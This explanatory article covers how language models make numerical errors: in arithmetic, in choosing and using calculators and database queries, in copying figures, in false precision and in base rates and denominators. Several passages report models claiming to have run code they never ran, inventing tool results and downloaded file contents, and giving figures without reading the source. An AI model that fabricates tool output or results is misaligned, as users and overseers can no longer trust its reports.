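| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The carry formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers worse than a flat average would have. This may be partly because carries are much larger in multiplication. Φ stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99. Each product also combines several smaller products, so what happens in other columns can hide an error near one boundary. Carries still mattered, since accuracy generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose.

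The last column of the table shows a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B made 3,542 errors in the tens column, and in 92.7% of them the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one. It might write 4 or 8 in place of 6, but seldom 5 or 7. Random guessing would give 44.4%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way. The model may have kept the right position on the circle with period 2 and lost it on the others, but Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so it may be peculiar to the Qwen family.

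Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, as a failed carry would cause. These percentages come from fewer cases, because only the longest products reach those columns. The preference for small digits described earlier might also affect which wrong digit a model writes.

### Why a quick check misses the error

When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by an average of 1.1%. Take 647 × 8,253, which is 5,339,691. An error of about 1.1% could turn it into 5,398,491. (This wrong answer is made up for illustration, and the average covers products of all lengths, so errors in seven-digit products may differ.)

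A reader who wants to check the answer might count the digits, estimate the size and perhaps look at the last digit:

| Check | 5,339,691 (correct) | 5,398,491 (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has seven digits | Yes | Yes |
| Is close to 650 × 8,000, or 5.2 million | 2.7% above | 3.8% above |
| Ends in 1, because 7 × 3 = 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Is divisible by 9, because 8,253 is | Yes | No |

The wrong answer passes the first three checks. An estimate made with rounded numbers is often off by several percent, so comparing the answer with it can't reveal an error of 1%. A model that gets the rough size right will nearly always pass this comparison.

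The check with 9 works better because it doesn't depend on size. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of the correct answer add up to 36, and those of the wrong one to 39. The general method, called casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9 and catches every error that isn't a multiple of 9. An answer with a single digit off by one always fails, so the method would also catch the missed carry in the choir sum. But few people would check a chatbot's answer this way.

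Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either. If every answer were off by about 1%, "about 5.4 million" would be a fair way to report 5,398,491, and the other digits would be false precision. But more than half of Qwen3.5-2B's answers were exactly right, and rounding those would discard correct digits. The reader needs to know which answers are wrong but can't tell from the digits.

Larger models also produce partly correct answers. Ni tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a range of number tasks, including arithmetic. On the longer inputs, the model got 40.2% of answers exactly right and 65.2% of digits right. If every answer counts equally in the digit figure, about 42% of the digits in the wrong answers were right, compared with about 10% expected from random digits.

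### Long sums on the strongest models

Scores like those of the five small models say little about the best systems of late 2026. Mohsenvand gave each model 220 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The table shows how many each one got exactly right:

| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits, out of 60 | Sums of 300 digits, out of 20 | Sums of 1,000 digits, out of 20 | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers, out of 120 |
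| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Each model tried each problem only once, so the small gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 means little. A 1,000-digit sum has about 200 close carries. If a model got each one wrong 2% of the time, it would get fewer than one in 50 of these sums right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 out of 20 right, which would correspond to an error rate below 0.1% per close carry, even if every wrong sum came from a carry.

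Language models have become much better at multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100, and the models it tested were often close to zero accuracy above that score. Two 20-digit numbers without zeros score 1,600, and the three leading models got all of their 20-digit multiplications right.

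In a smaller test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) found no model in May 2025 that could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got this and six easier products right in all five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from the marking, because JavaScript had rounded the expected answer in the earlier run.

Writing out the steps helps mainly on longer problems. When Ni switched Google's Gemini 3 from minimal to extensive reasoning, its score rose from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs but fell from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. Extensive reasoning also used 21 times as many tokens.

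The best models' remaining errors are hard to spot. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven in total, and each was a complete answer that looked correct but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors were easier to notice because the model ran out of tokens.

Mohsenvand also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, the weakest model in the comparison, to do arithmetic as people do on paper. The model was given only three cells of the page at a time, while an ordinary program moved it from step to step, and it got all 220 problems right. There are only 2,446 possible views of three cells, so if the model handles each one correctly and the program is correct, the answer is guaranteed to be right for a problem of any length. In ordinary written working, each step can depend on everything the model has written so far, and Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can then rule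 out an error on a longer problem.

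## What calculators, code and data lookup fix, and what they do not

A calculator removes most of the arithmetic errors models make unaided, but the model still has to choose the inputs and report the result. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many musical scores Britain's choir singers buy in a year. The model assumes there are 3.2 million singers, 14% of them buy scores, and each buyer gets 2.7 a year. It can multiply these numbers using a tool call, a request to an outside program such as a calculator, a code runner or a database.

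The model first has to write a marker that opens a tool call, instead of starting its answer. It then writes the expression, 3200000 × 0.14 × 2.7. The software around the model pauses it, runs the calculation and adds the result, 1209600, to the text the model reads. The model then copies the number into a sentence. It produces the marker, the expression and the sentence by predicting tokens, and it can make a mistake in any of them.

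### Deciding to use the tool

Small models often skip a calculator when they need one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without a calculator. If any attempt was wrong, the researchers counted the model as needing a calculator for that problem. They then offered the model a calculator and recorded whether it used it.

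| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Skipped it there | Used it on problems it could do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 75% | 31% |

A model counts as needing help with a problem even if it gets the answer right nine times in ten, so skipping some of the calls would have done no harm. But Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and on 31% of those where it didn't, so it would have done better by choosing at random.

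The models seem to have the information they need to choose better. For most of them, Cheng and colleagues could train a probe to estimate from internal activity whether the model needed the calculator. Most of the bad choices came from not acting on that information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a clearer signal in six models. Given one question that needed a tool and one that didn't, its probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

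Using a calculator more often doesn't always make a model more accurate. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On plain multiplication, a calculator usually removed the errors when the model used it properly. On word problems with large numbers, it corrected some answers and made others wrong, because the model still had to work out what to multiply and what to do with the result. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, called the calculator on 97% of the word problems and got 2% of them right. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of the problems, it got 14% right.

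Search has a similar problem. When GPT-5.5 described people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about, it scored 0.85 for accuracy both without search and when it could choose to search, which it did 32% of the time. Searching only where it turned out to help would have raised the score to 0.94. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the better of two noisy scores afterwards inflates the result, but GPT-5.5 clearly wasn't choosing its searches well.

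### Calculations that never happened

A model can write "I ran this in Python and got 1,209,600" without having run anything, and the reader can't tell from the sentence. Normally, software pauses the model after it writes the code, runs the code and supplies the result. Without a code runner, the model can keep going and write the output itself. Code in the training text is often followed by its output, so a made-up result is a natural continuation.

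In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code. The model claimed to have run code anyway and presented figures as the output. OpenAI has since replaced o3, and developers now report on this kind of behavior in system cards, the documents they publish about their tests of new models.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for prompts that require a tool the model lacks. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote both a fake tool call and a fake result, while Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Because all of these prompts require a missing tool, such inventions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use.

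OpenAI measured ordinary use more directly, on real coding tasks from its own employees. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported behavior that a user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 tasks. Making up research results was one of OpenAI's two examples of such behavior, so it alone must be less common than that.

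A broken tool can also lead a model to invent data. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) whose download tool didn't work. Some made up the contents of the file they were supposed to download and saved them under that file's name. If an agent later takes a number from the made-up file, it can copy every digit correctly and still report an invented figure.

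*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find exact figures in scanned US Treasury records. One agent, Grok 4.7, gave a number before reading any page in 36 of its 210 attempts, often just after an upload had failed. One of its answers was 1234.56.

### Exact products of rough inputs

Even when a calculator works perfectly, it can make false precision worse. A model working out the sales of scores without one might write "about 1.2 million". The calculator returns 1,209,600, and the model may well copy every digit. A code runner can add even more digits. In Python, the same expression gives 1209600.0000000002, because the computer stores 0.14 and 2.7 in binary with tiny errors.

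The inputs don't justify these digits. Even if 3.2 million, 0.14 and 2.7 were correct apart from rounding, the true product could be anywhere between 1.13 and 1.30 million. But they are the model's guesses, so they are much less certain than that. Suppose each could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, so the number of singers could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 million.

Logarithms make it easier to combine these uncertainties, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add up. For inputs uncertain by factors of k₁, k₂ and k₃, the product is uncertain by a factor of K, where

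(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²

When every k is 2, ln K is √3 × ln 2, or 1.20, and K is about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying 1,209,600 by 3.3 gives about 0.4 million and 4 million, so the model should answer "roughly 0.4 to 4 million". If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2 of its true value, and the errors in the logarithms follow bell curves, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3.3 of its true value.

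Three factors of 2 multiply to 8, but K is smaller because independent errors partly cancel. But the errors may not be independent. If all three guesses came from a survey that mostly reached keen singers, they would probably all be too high.

| Uncertainty of the three inputs | Uncertainty of the product | Range for the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factors of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 | Factor of 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 million |
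| Factors of 2, 1.1 and 1.1 | Factor of 2.0 | 0.6 to 2.5 million |
| Factors of 2, 2 and 2 | Factor of 3.3 | 0.4 to 4 million |
| Factors of 2, 2 and 2, with all errors in the same direction | Factor of 8 | 0.15 to 9.7 million |

As the second row shows, the least certain input largely determines the uncertainty of the product, so looking up a different input may not reduce it much. If a database gave the exact number of singers as 3,214,876 and the other two inputs remained guesses, the uncertainty would fall only from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 2.7. The calculator would return 1,215,223.128, which looks more exact than before.

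A code runner could calculate the range instead, for example by drawing thousands of random values for each input and multiplying them. But the model has to write the uncertainty into the code, because a calculator processes "0.14" the same way whether it is a guess or a measurement.

### Queries that answer a different question

A model can replace guesses with recorded figures from a database if it retrieves the right ones. It usually does this by writing a query in SQL, the standard database query language. The database returns an error if the query has invalid syntax or names a column that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when a valid query retrieves something other than what the user asked for.

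Suppose a choir federation wants to know how many choirs joined in 2025, and its membership year starts in September. A query that counts from January to December might return 212, and one that follows the membership year might return 187. Both counts are exact, but only the second answers the question the federation meant.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,066 questions of this sort, drawn from real business records in areas such as finance and human resources. Nearly all depended on something that wasn't in the question or the database layout, such as how the company defined a measure or when its financial year began. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as an expert's query. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 6.8% right from the questions alone and 15.9% when it also had the company's documents.

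To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers gave one main label to each of 982 failed queries by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max:

| Main error | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong filter, such as a missing condition or the wrong category | 54.6% |
| Wrong scope, such as the wrong period or department | 14.4% |
| Wrong aggregation, such as the wrong grouping or the wrong total for a rate | 10.0% |
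| Everything else, including invalid SQL | 21.1% |

Liao and colleagues don't report what share of the failed queries ran. But invalid SQL was only part of the last group, and a database would run most queries with a wrong filter or period, so most of the failures probably returned a result that looked normal.

Such low scores might suggest that the questions were unfair, so it helps to know how people did. The researchers had experts answer 212 of them:

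| Information provided with the question | Claude Code | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database layout only | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Database layout and full documents | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Database layout and short notes on the relevant rules | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Even the experts got more than half the questions wrong with the full documents, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it was to find the right rule. But the short notes almost doubled the experts' score and raised Claude Code's by less than six points. The agent evidently had trouble with more than finding the rule, since it often couldn't turn the rule into a correct query. The questions all come from one business, and Anthropic and others have since released stronger models, so the percentages may not hold for other businesses or newer models.

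### Reading and copying the result

A figure can also change between the source and the answer. In Tambi and colleagues' test, the best of ten agents, Claude Opus 5.5, found the right figure in 64.8% of attempts, and the worst, GPT-5.6 Terra, in 16.7%. About three quarters of the failed attempts ended in a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers had just one wrong digit.

One task was to find the balance of the states' unemployment trust fund accounts in June 1945, which was $6,679,298,407.45. In the scan, the 8 is faint and looks like a 6. Sixteen of the 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45, which is $2,000 too low. Either reading would be correct for someone who needed only "about $6.7 billion", but the task required an answer to the cent. An agent could have identified the faint digit by checking the table's totals.

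Agents don't always act on such checks. In seven tasks, the printed figure was a mistake that didn't match the table's totals. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had indicated the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway. One of the seven tasks asked how much a Census Bureau account had grown between 1979 and 1980, to two decimals. The correct answer was 9.11%, but eight of the 30 attempts gave 9.13% because of a misprinted subtotal. Both figures round to 9.1%, so the answer was wrong only in the second decimal.

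Asking again would often have produced the same mistake. An agent gave the same wrong number in all three of its attempts in 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and task, and 62% of the wrong numbers also came from at least one other agent. Several models can misread the same smudged digit, so their agreement is not evidence that the reading is right. However, the tasks favor faint figures, because the researchers chose table cells they could confirm from the totals. Tambi and colleagues also work for the company that built the test's simulated file store.

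Clean digital text removes the reading problem, but models can still make mistakes when copying numbers from it. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) had models copy long lists of high-precision numbers into Python code. Some could reliably copy 100 numbers, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake. The test counted a number as wrong even if the model had only changed its format.

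Copying a single number is much easier, but the model may copy it from a source that shows too many digits. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. For one question, the program's report gave a pH (a measure of acidity) of 2.751. The agent could also request a second file that gave the same result as 2.75065, which is finer than an ordinary pH meter can measure.

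When the software put the report straight into the agent's context, the agent mostly answered from it. When the software saved the report as a file with a table of contents, three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, did not open it in 42% to 60% of their attempts. They usually read the file with more digits instead, and then often cut digits off rather than rounding, turning 2.75065 into 2.750 instead of 2.751. GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off number in 26 of the 35 cases where rounding gave a different answer, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

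The test offered multiple-choice answers that mostly differed in the last digit, so it penalized extra digits more than ordinary use would. But extra digits also appeared when there were no answer options. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to fill in the number itself, and for 97 of the 145 questions it saw no part of the report. Of those 97 answers, 87 had more digits than the report gave.

Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, and GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated number in 17 of 25 cases. Telling them that the report was authoritative and that they should copy its value exactly did help. They then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. This works because the report's designer had already chosen a sensible number of digits. The OpenAI models ran without extra reasoning enabled, and they might round better with it.

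### Checking a displayed figure against its source

Ordinary software can check whether a model copied a number correctly, without relying on the model. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* describes one way to do this. A retrieval program fetches each value from a database together with an ID, the name of the statistic, the place, the date and the unit. The model must wrap any number it takes from this data in a tag that contains the ID. Before the answer appears on screen, a separate program looks up the ID and compares the two numbers. If they match, it marks the number as verified, and if they don't, it adds a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark. Only the checking program can add the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing a tick.

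Whoever sets up the system decides what counts as a match. PCN has four rules:

- The exact rule requires the two numbers to be equal.
- The rounding rule rounds both numbers to a set number of decimals and compares the results.
- The alias rule allows a change of scale, such as 5K for 5,000.
- The tolerance rule accepts a number within a set distance of the source value, but only if the model adds a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 5%, "about 5.5%" would pass for a source value of 5.69%, but "5.5%" would not.

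The rule a checker uses to match numbers can favor false precision. In PCN's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the checker attached a warning because the exact rule accepts only all 15 digits, although no statistical office can measure growth that finely. PCN's sample instructions to the model are also falsely precise, giving the country's 2020 output as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars, to a tenth of a cent.

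The rounding rule accepts 5.69%, but it has a gap. Because it rounds both numbers, it ignores any digits beyond the chosen decimal place, even if they are wrong. A rule that PCN doesn't include would close this gap by rounding only the source value, to as many decimals as the answer shows:

| Number in the answer | Exact rule | Rounding rule, one decimal | Source rounded to the decimals shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
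| 5.69201612823412% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5.69% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 5.7439% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 6% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6.0% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Even this rule would pass all 15 digits, because it checks only that the answer agrees with the source. To catch false precision in the source, the database would have to store an uncertainty with each value, and the checker would have to reject digits finer than that uncertainty.

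PCN doesn't check whether the source is right or whether the model's reasoning is sound. It also compares only the numbers, so a sentence that gives the 2024 figure as growth for 2023 would still get the mark, although a reader who looked up the number's source could spot the mismatch. It doesn't cover figures that the model calculates from several source values, and it relies on the model to tag its numbers. The paper proves that the checker applies its rules correctly, but gives no figures on how often models use the tags.

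*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar rule for agents that work on electricity networks, but one that does cover calculated figures. The agent may report a number only if a trusted program produced it, and a checker reruns the program to confirm each number. This works only where such a program exists. Forecasts of electricity demand have none, so the checker can confirm only that the number has the right format and lies within an allowed range.

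## Wrong base rates, denominators and time periods

A calculation can be correct to the last digit and still give the wrong figure, for example when a database query counts choirs for the wrong membership year. A language model makes the same kind of error when it leaves out how common something is, divides by the wrong total, or mixes up a yearly risk with the risk over several years.

### Bayes' rule and a screening test

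A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone considers particular evidence, such as a test result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example from breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of women who don't (its specificity). The problem is to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

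It helps to imagine 10,000 women:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 women who test positive, 80 (about 7.5%) have cancer. Most positive results are false alarms because far more women are free of cancer than have it. Physicians have mistakenly given the test's sensitivity, 80%, as the answer, which is more than ten times the correct figure.

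Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities. If p is the base rate, the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive is 0.8 × p. The probability that she doesn't have cancer but tests positive anyway is 0.1 × (1 − p). The chance of cancer after a positive test is the first as a share of both:

P(cancer, given a positive test) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

For p = 1%, this gives 0.008/0.107, or 7.48% to two decimals. Those decimals are false precision, because the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

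| Base rate | Chance of cancer after a positive test |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 1.5% | 11% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |

If "1%" is a rounded figure, the true base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the answer between 4% and 11%. Rounding in the specificity matters less, since a true value between 89.5% and 90.5% would put the answer between 7.1% and 7.8%. To justify "7.48%", someone would have to know the base rate to within 0.0007 percentage points, or about one woman in 140,000, and the other two inputs exactly. "About 7%" is a reasonable answer, but "roughly 4% to 11%" is better if the base rate is only a rounded guess.

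Choosing the wrong population causes a larger error than any of this rounding. The 1% applies to women who come for routine screening. If 10% of women with a particular symptom had cancer, a woman with that symptom who tested positive would have a 47% chance of having it. A chatbot that used the 1% base rate for her would underestimate her chance by 40 percentage points.

### Whether models neglect base rates

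People often give base rates too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect. *BASIL* (2025) summarizes several early studies suggesting that language models are also poor at this kind of reasoning, including one in which models deviated more from Bayes' rule than people did.

The best current models do well when a problem states all the numbers clearly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 20 scenarios like the screening example, each with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy. Six setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave answers very close to the correct ones. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, did well.

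Smaller models had much more trouble when Jhang put the numbers into a short story. The table shows how far their answers were from the correct probability when they gave a single estimate:

| Model | Average error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 |

These averages cover only eight stories, and they include answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 7, which made the task harder for some models. But Qwen3-8B did no better on the ordinary scale from 0 to 100, where 14 of its 32 answers, across all the ways Jhang asked, nearly matched a percentage in the story. A model that answers "80%" because the story mentions an 80% detection rate makes the same mistake as the physicians.

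Outside a test, users seldom state the base rate, so the model has to find one. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The models had to estimate the probability of the outcome for a new case and make decisions under nine settings of the penalties for each kind of mistake.

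GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no points on problems with one feature or none when they could reason first. Their probabilities may still have been slightly wrong, because a small error loses points only if it changes a decision. With three or five features, even models that had lost no points on the simpler problems began to lose some, mainly because their probabilities were wrong.

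Part of the reason may be that the models counted the wrong group of past cases. In Sun and colleagues' data, the probability depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt didn't mention this rule. A model could have looked for past cases with exactly the same features. The models' errors were smaller when the researchers calculated the correct probabilities from those exact matches.

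Either choice may be reasonable, but they rest on very different amounts of data. Five features make ten possible pairs, so of the 50 past cases on the list with exactly two features, only about five would match any particular pair. If three of those five had the outcome, the model could correctly calculate a rate of 60.0%, but five cases are far too few to support even the first digit.

Models can also state a probability too precisely by putting it at exactly 0% or 100%. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models, about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, were told that one of the two people had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of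 doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

Both models' final answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own estimates, so they weren't neglecting the base rate. But in 99% to 100% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. With that estimate, Bayes' rule gives a 100% probability that the person who operated was a doctor, whatever the base rate. All 210 of Claude's final answers were exactly 100% when it gave these shares before the other estimates, but its typical final answer was 95% when it gave them last.

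A made-up example shows how the probability changes if the share of female nurses who perform surgery is not zero. Suppose that 25% of female doctors perform surgery and that, before we learn the woman operated, there is a 30% chance that she is the doctor and a 70% chance that she is the nurse. If 1% of female nurses also perform surgery, learning that she operated raises the chance that she is the doctor to 91%. If 0.1% do, the chance rises to 99%. It reaches 100% only if the share is exactly zero, and a model is very unlikely to have evidence that no nurse in the country, under any description of the job, has ever performed surgery.

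*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three older models were often biased in their judgments, and that telling them to think carefully and use only objective facts lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points. These results are weak evidence about base rates because they combine base-rate neglect with 29 other biases. The scoring is also debatable. In one example, a model estimates whether a new range of cleaning products will succeed, then estimates again after learning that a competitor's similar range sold well. The test treats a change of more than 10 points as bias, but a sensible forecaster might well raise the estimate.

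### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy because some of the errors cancel. Jhang tested whether this also works for models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right.

On the clearly stated problems, this increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by 1.0 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 0.6, and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's. A second experiment compared several ways of asking in four other setups, mostly smaller models. One task was like the screening example. In the other, the model had to calculate an overall success rate for two groups that made up 60% and 40% of a population.

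| What the model had to write | Average error, test results | Average error, two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One estimate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| The arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Several estimates | 7.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |

Using several estimates improved answers about the two groups but worsened answers about the test results. Writing out the arithmetic worked best on both. Averaging the same estimates with and without weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights must have changed the estimates that the models wrote.

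One likely reason for the poor results is that five estimates in one reply aren't independent. Each estimate is conditioned on the earlier ones, so if the model ignores the base rate in the first, it will probably ignore it in the rest, and averaging them won't remove the shared error.

Averaging several estimates can also create surplus digits. In one of Jhang's examples, the model had to estimate the chance that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and the weighted average came to 1.925%. The spread of the five estimates is useful, and it shows that the digits after the first in the average mean little.

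### Shares of different totals

A denominator is the total that a rate or percentage is a share of. A percentage given without its denominator can be correct but badly misleading. In October 2026, the music streaming service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days, but only 1% to 3% of streams (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

If a user asks how much of the music on Deezer is AI-generated, a model could answer "over half" or "1% to 3%" and cite the same company for either figure. The first is a share of the tracks uploaded on peak days, and the second is a share of what people and bots play. Neither is the share of tracks in Deezer's catalogue, which is arguably what the user asked for. Even "over half of uploads" would be incomplete without saying that the figure is for peak days, which aren't typical.

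Combining percentages can introduce further errors. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, for example played by bots to collect royalties. A model might multiply the remaining 15% by AI music's 1% to 3% share of streams and report that genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of streams. The multiplication is right, but it applies a 2025 figure to 2026 streams and treats "up to 85%" as the usual rate. These numbers support nothing more precise than "probably under 1% of streams".

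Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found a denominator problem in estimates of the harm from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They had two panels of five simulated experts, one run by GPT-5.1 and the other by Claude Opus 4.1, estimate how AI would change the size of ransom payments. They told the panels in a briefing that 30% of victims pay, and that the average payment among those victims is $550,000.

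Four of the five experts in each panel began by multiplying these numbers to get $165,000. In 100 successful attacks, 30 victims would pay a total of $16.5 million, or $165,000 per attack and $550,000 per payment. The question was about payments, so the panels' estimates were much too low.

The question was ambiguous, so the error was only partly the models' fault. When the researchers asked explicitly about the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human experts' median. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human figure but reached 1.7 times it for the most capable AI. Lorenz and Fritz could trace the error because the models had written out their reasoning, without which $165,000 would have looked as plausible as $550,000.

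### Percentages of percentages

Suppose the share of choirs that rehearse in a church falls from 40% to 30%. The absolute change is 10 percentage points, and the relative change is 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. If a model writes that the share "fell by 10%", a careful reader will conclude that it fell to 36%.

Relative changes between small percentages are especially uncertain when the percentages are rounded. If a share rises from 1% to 3%, both rounded to the nearest whole percent, the true increase could be as small as 1 point (from 1.5% to 2.5%) or as large as 3 points (from 0.5% to 3.5%). The relative increase could be anywhere from 67% to 600%, so a model that reports "a 200% increase" is being too precise, because the data don't support even the first digit.

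Relative changes can also make a small risk sound large. A 20% increase could take a risk from 5 in 100 to 6 in 100, or from 5 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. A related confusion caused alarm in 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of causes of cancer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) explains that the category shows whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk, and that the announcement didn't make this clear.

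Medical studies often report odds, which use yet another denominator. A risk divides the people who have an event by everyone, while odds divide them by the people who don't have it. A risk of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), which describes a system for combining medical findings, notes that converting a ratio of odds into a ratio of risks requires extra information, such as the baseline risk. The table shows why, using a treatment that doubles the odds:

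| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Increase in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 98% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

If a model rewrites "odds ratio 2.0" as "doubles the risk", the claim is nearly right for the first row and quite wrong for the last.

### Converting annual and cumulative risk

Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at least once within a stated period. If the risk is p each year and stays the same, the probability of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. The probability of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is

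R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the annual risk is

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the risk of a heart attack over ten years is 20%, and the patient asks a chatbot for the risk per year. If the risk is the same every year, the answer is 2.2%. Dividing by ten gives 2.0%, which is too low because the annual risk applies only to people who haven't yet had a heart attack, and there are fewer of them each year. If the 20% was rounded to the nearest percentage point, the annual risk is between 2.1% and 2.3%, so even with constant risk, "2.2%" is about as precise as the answer can be.

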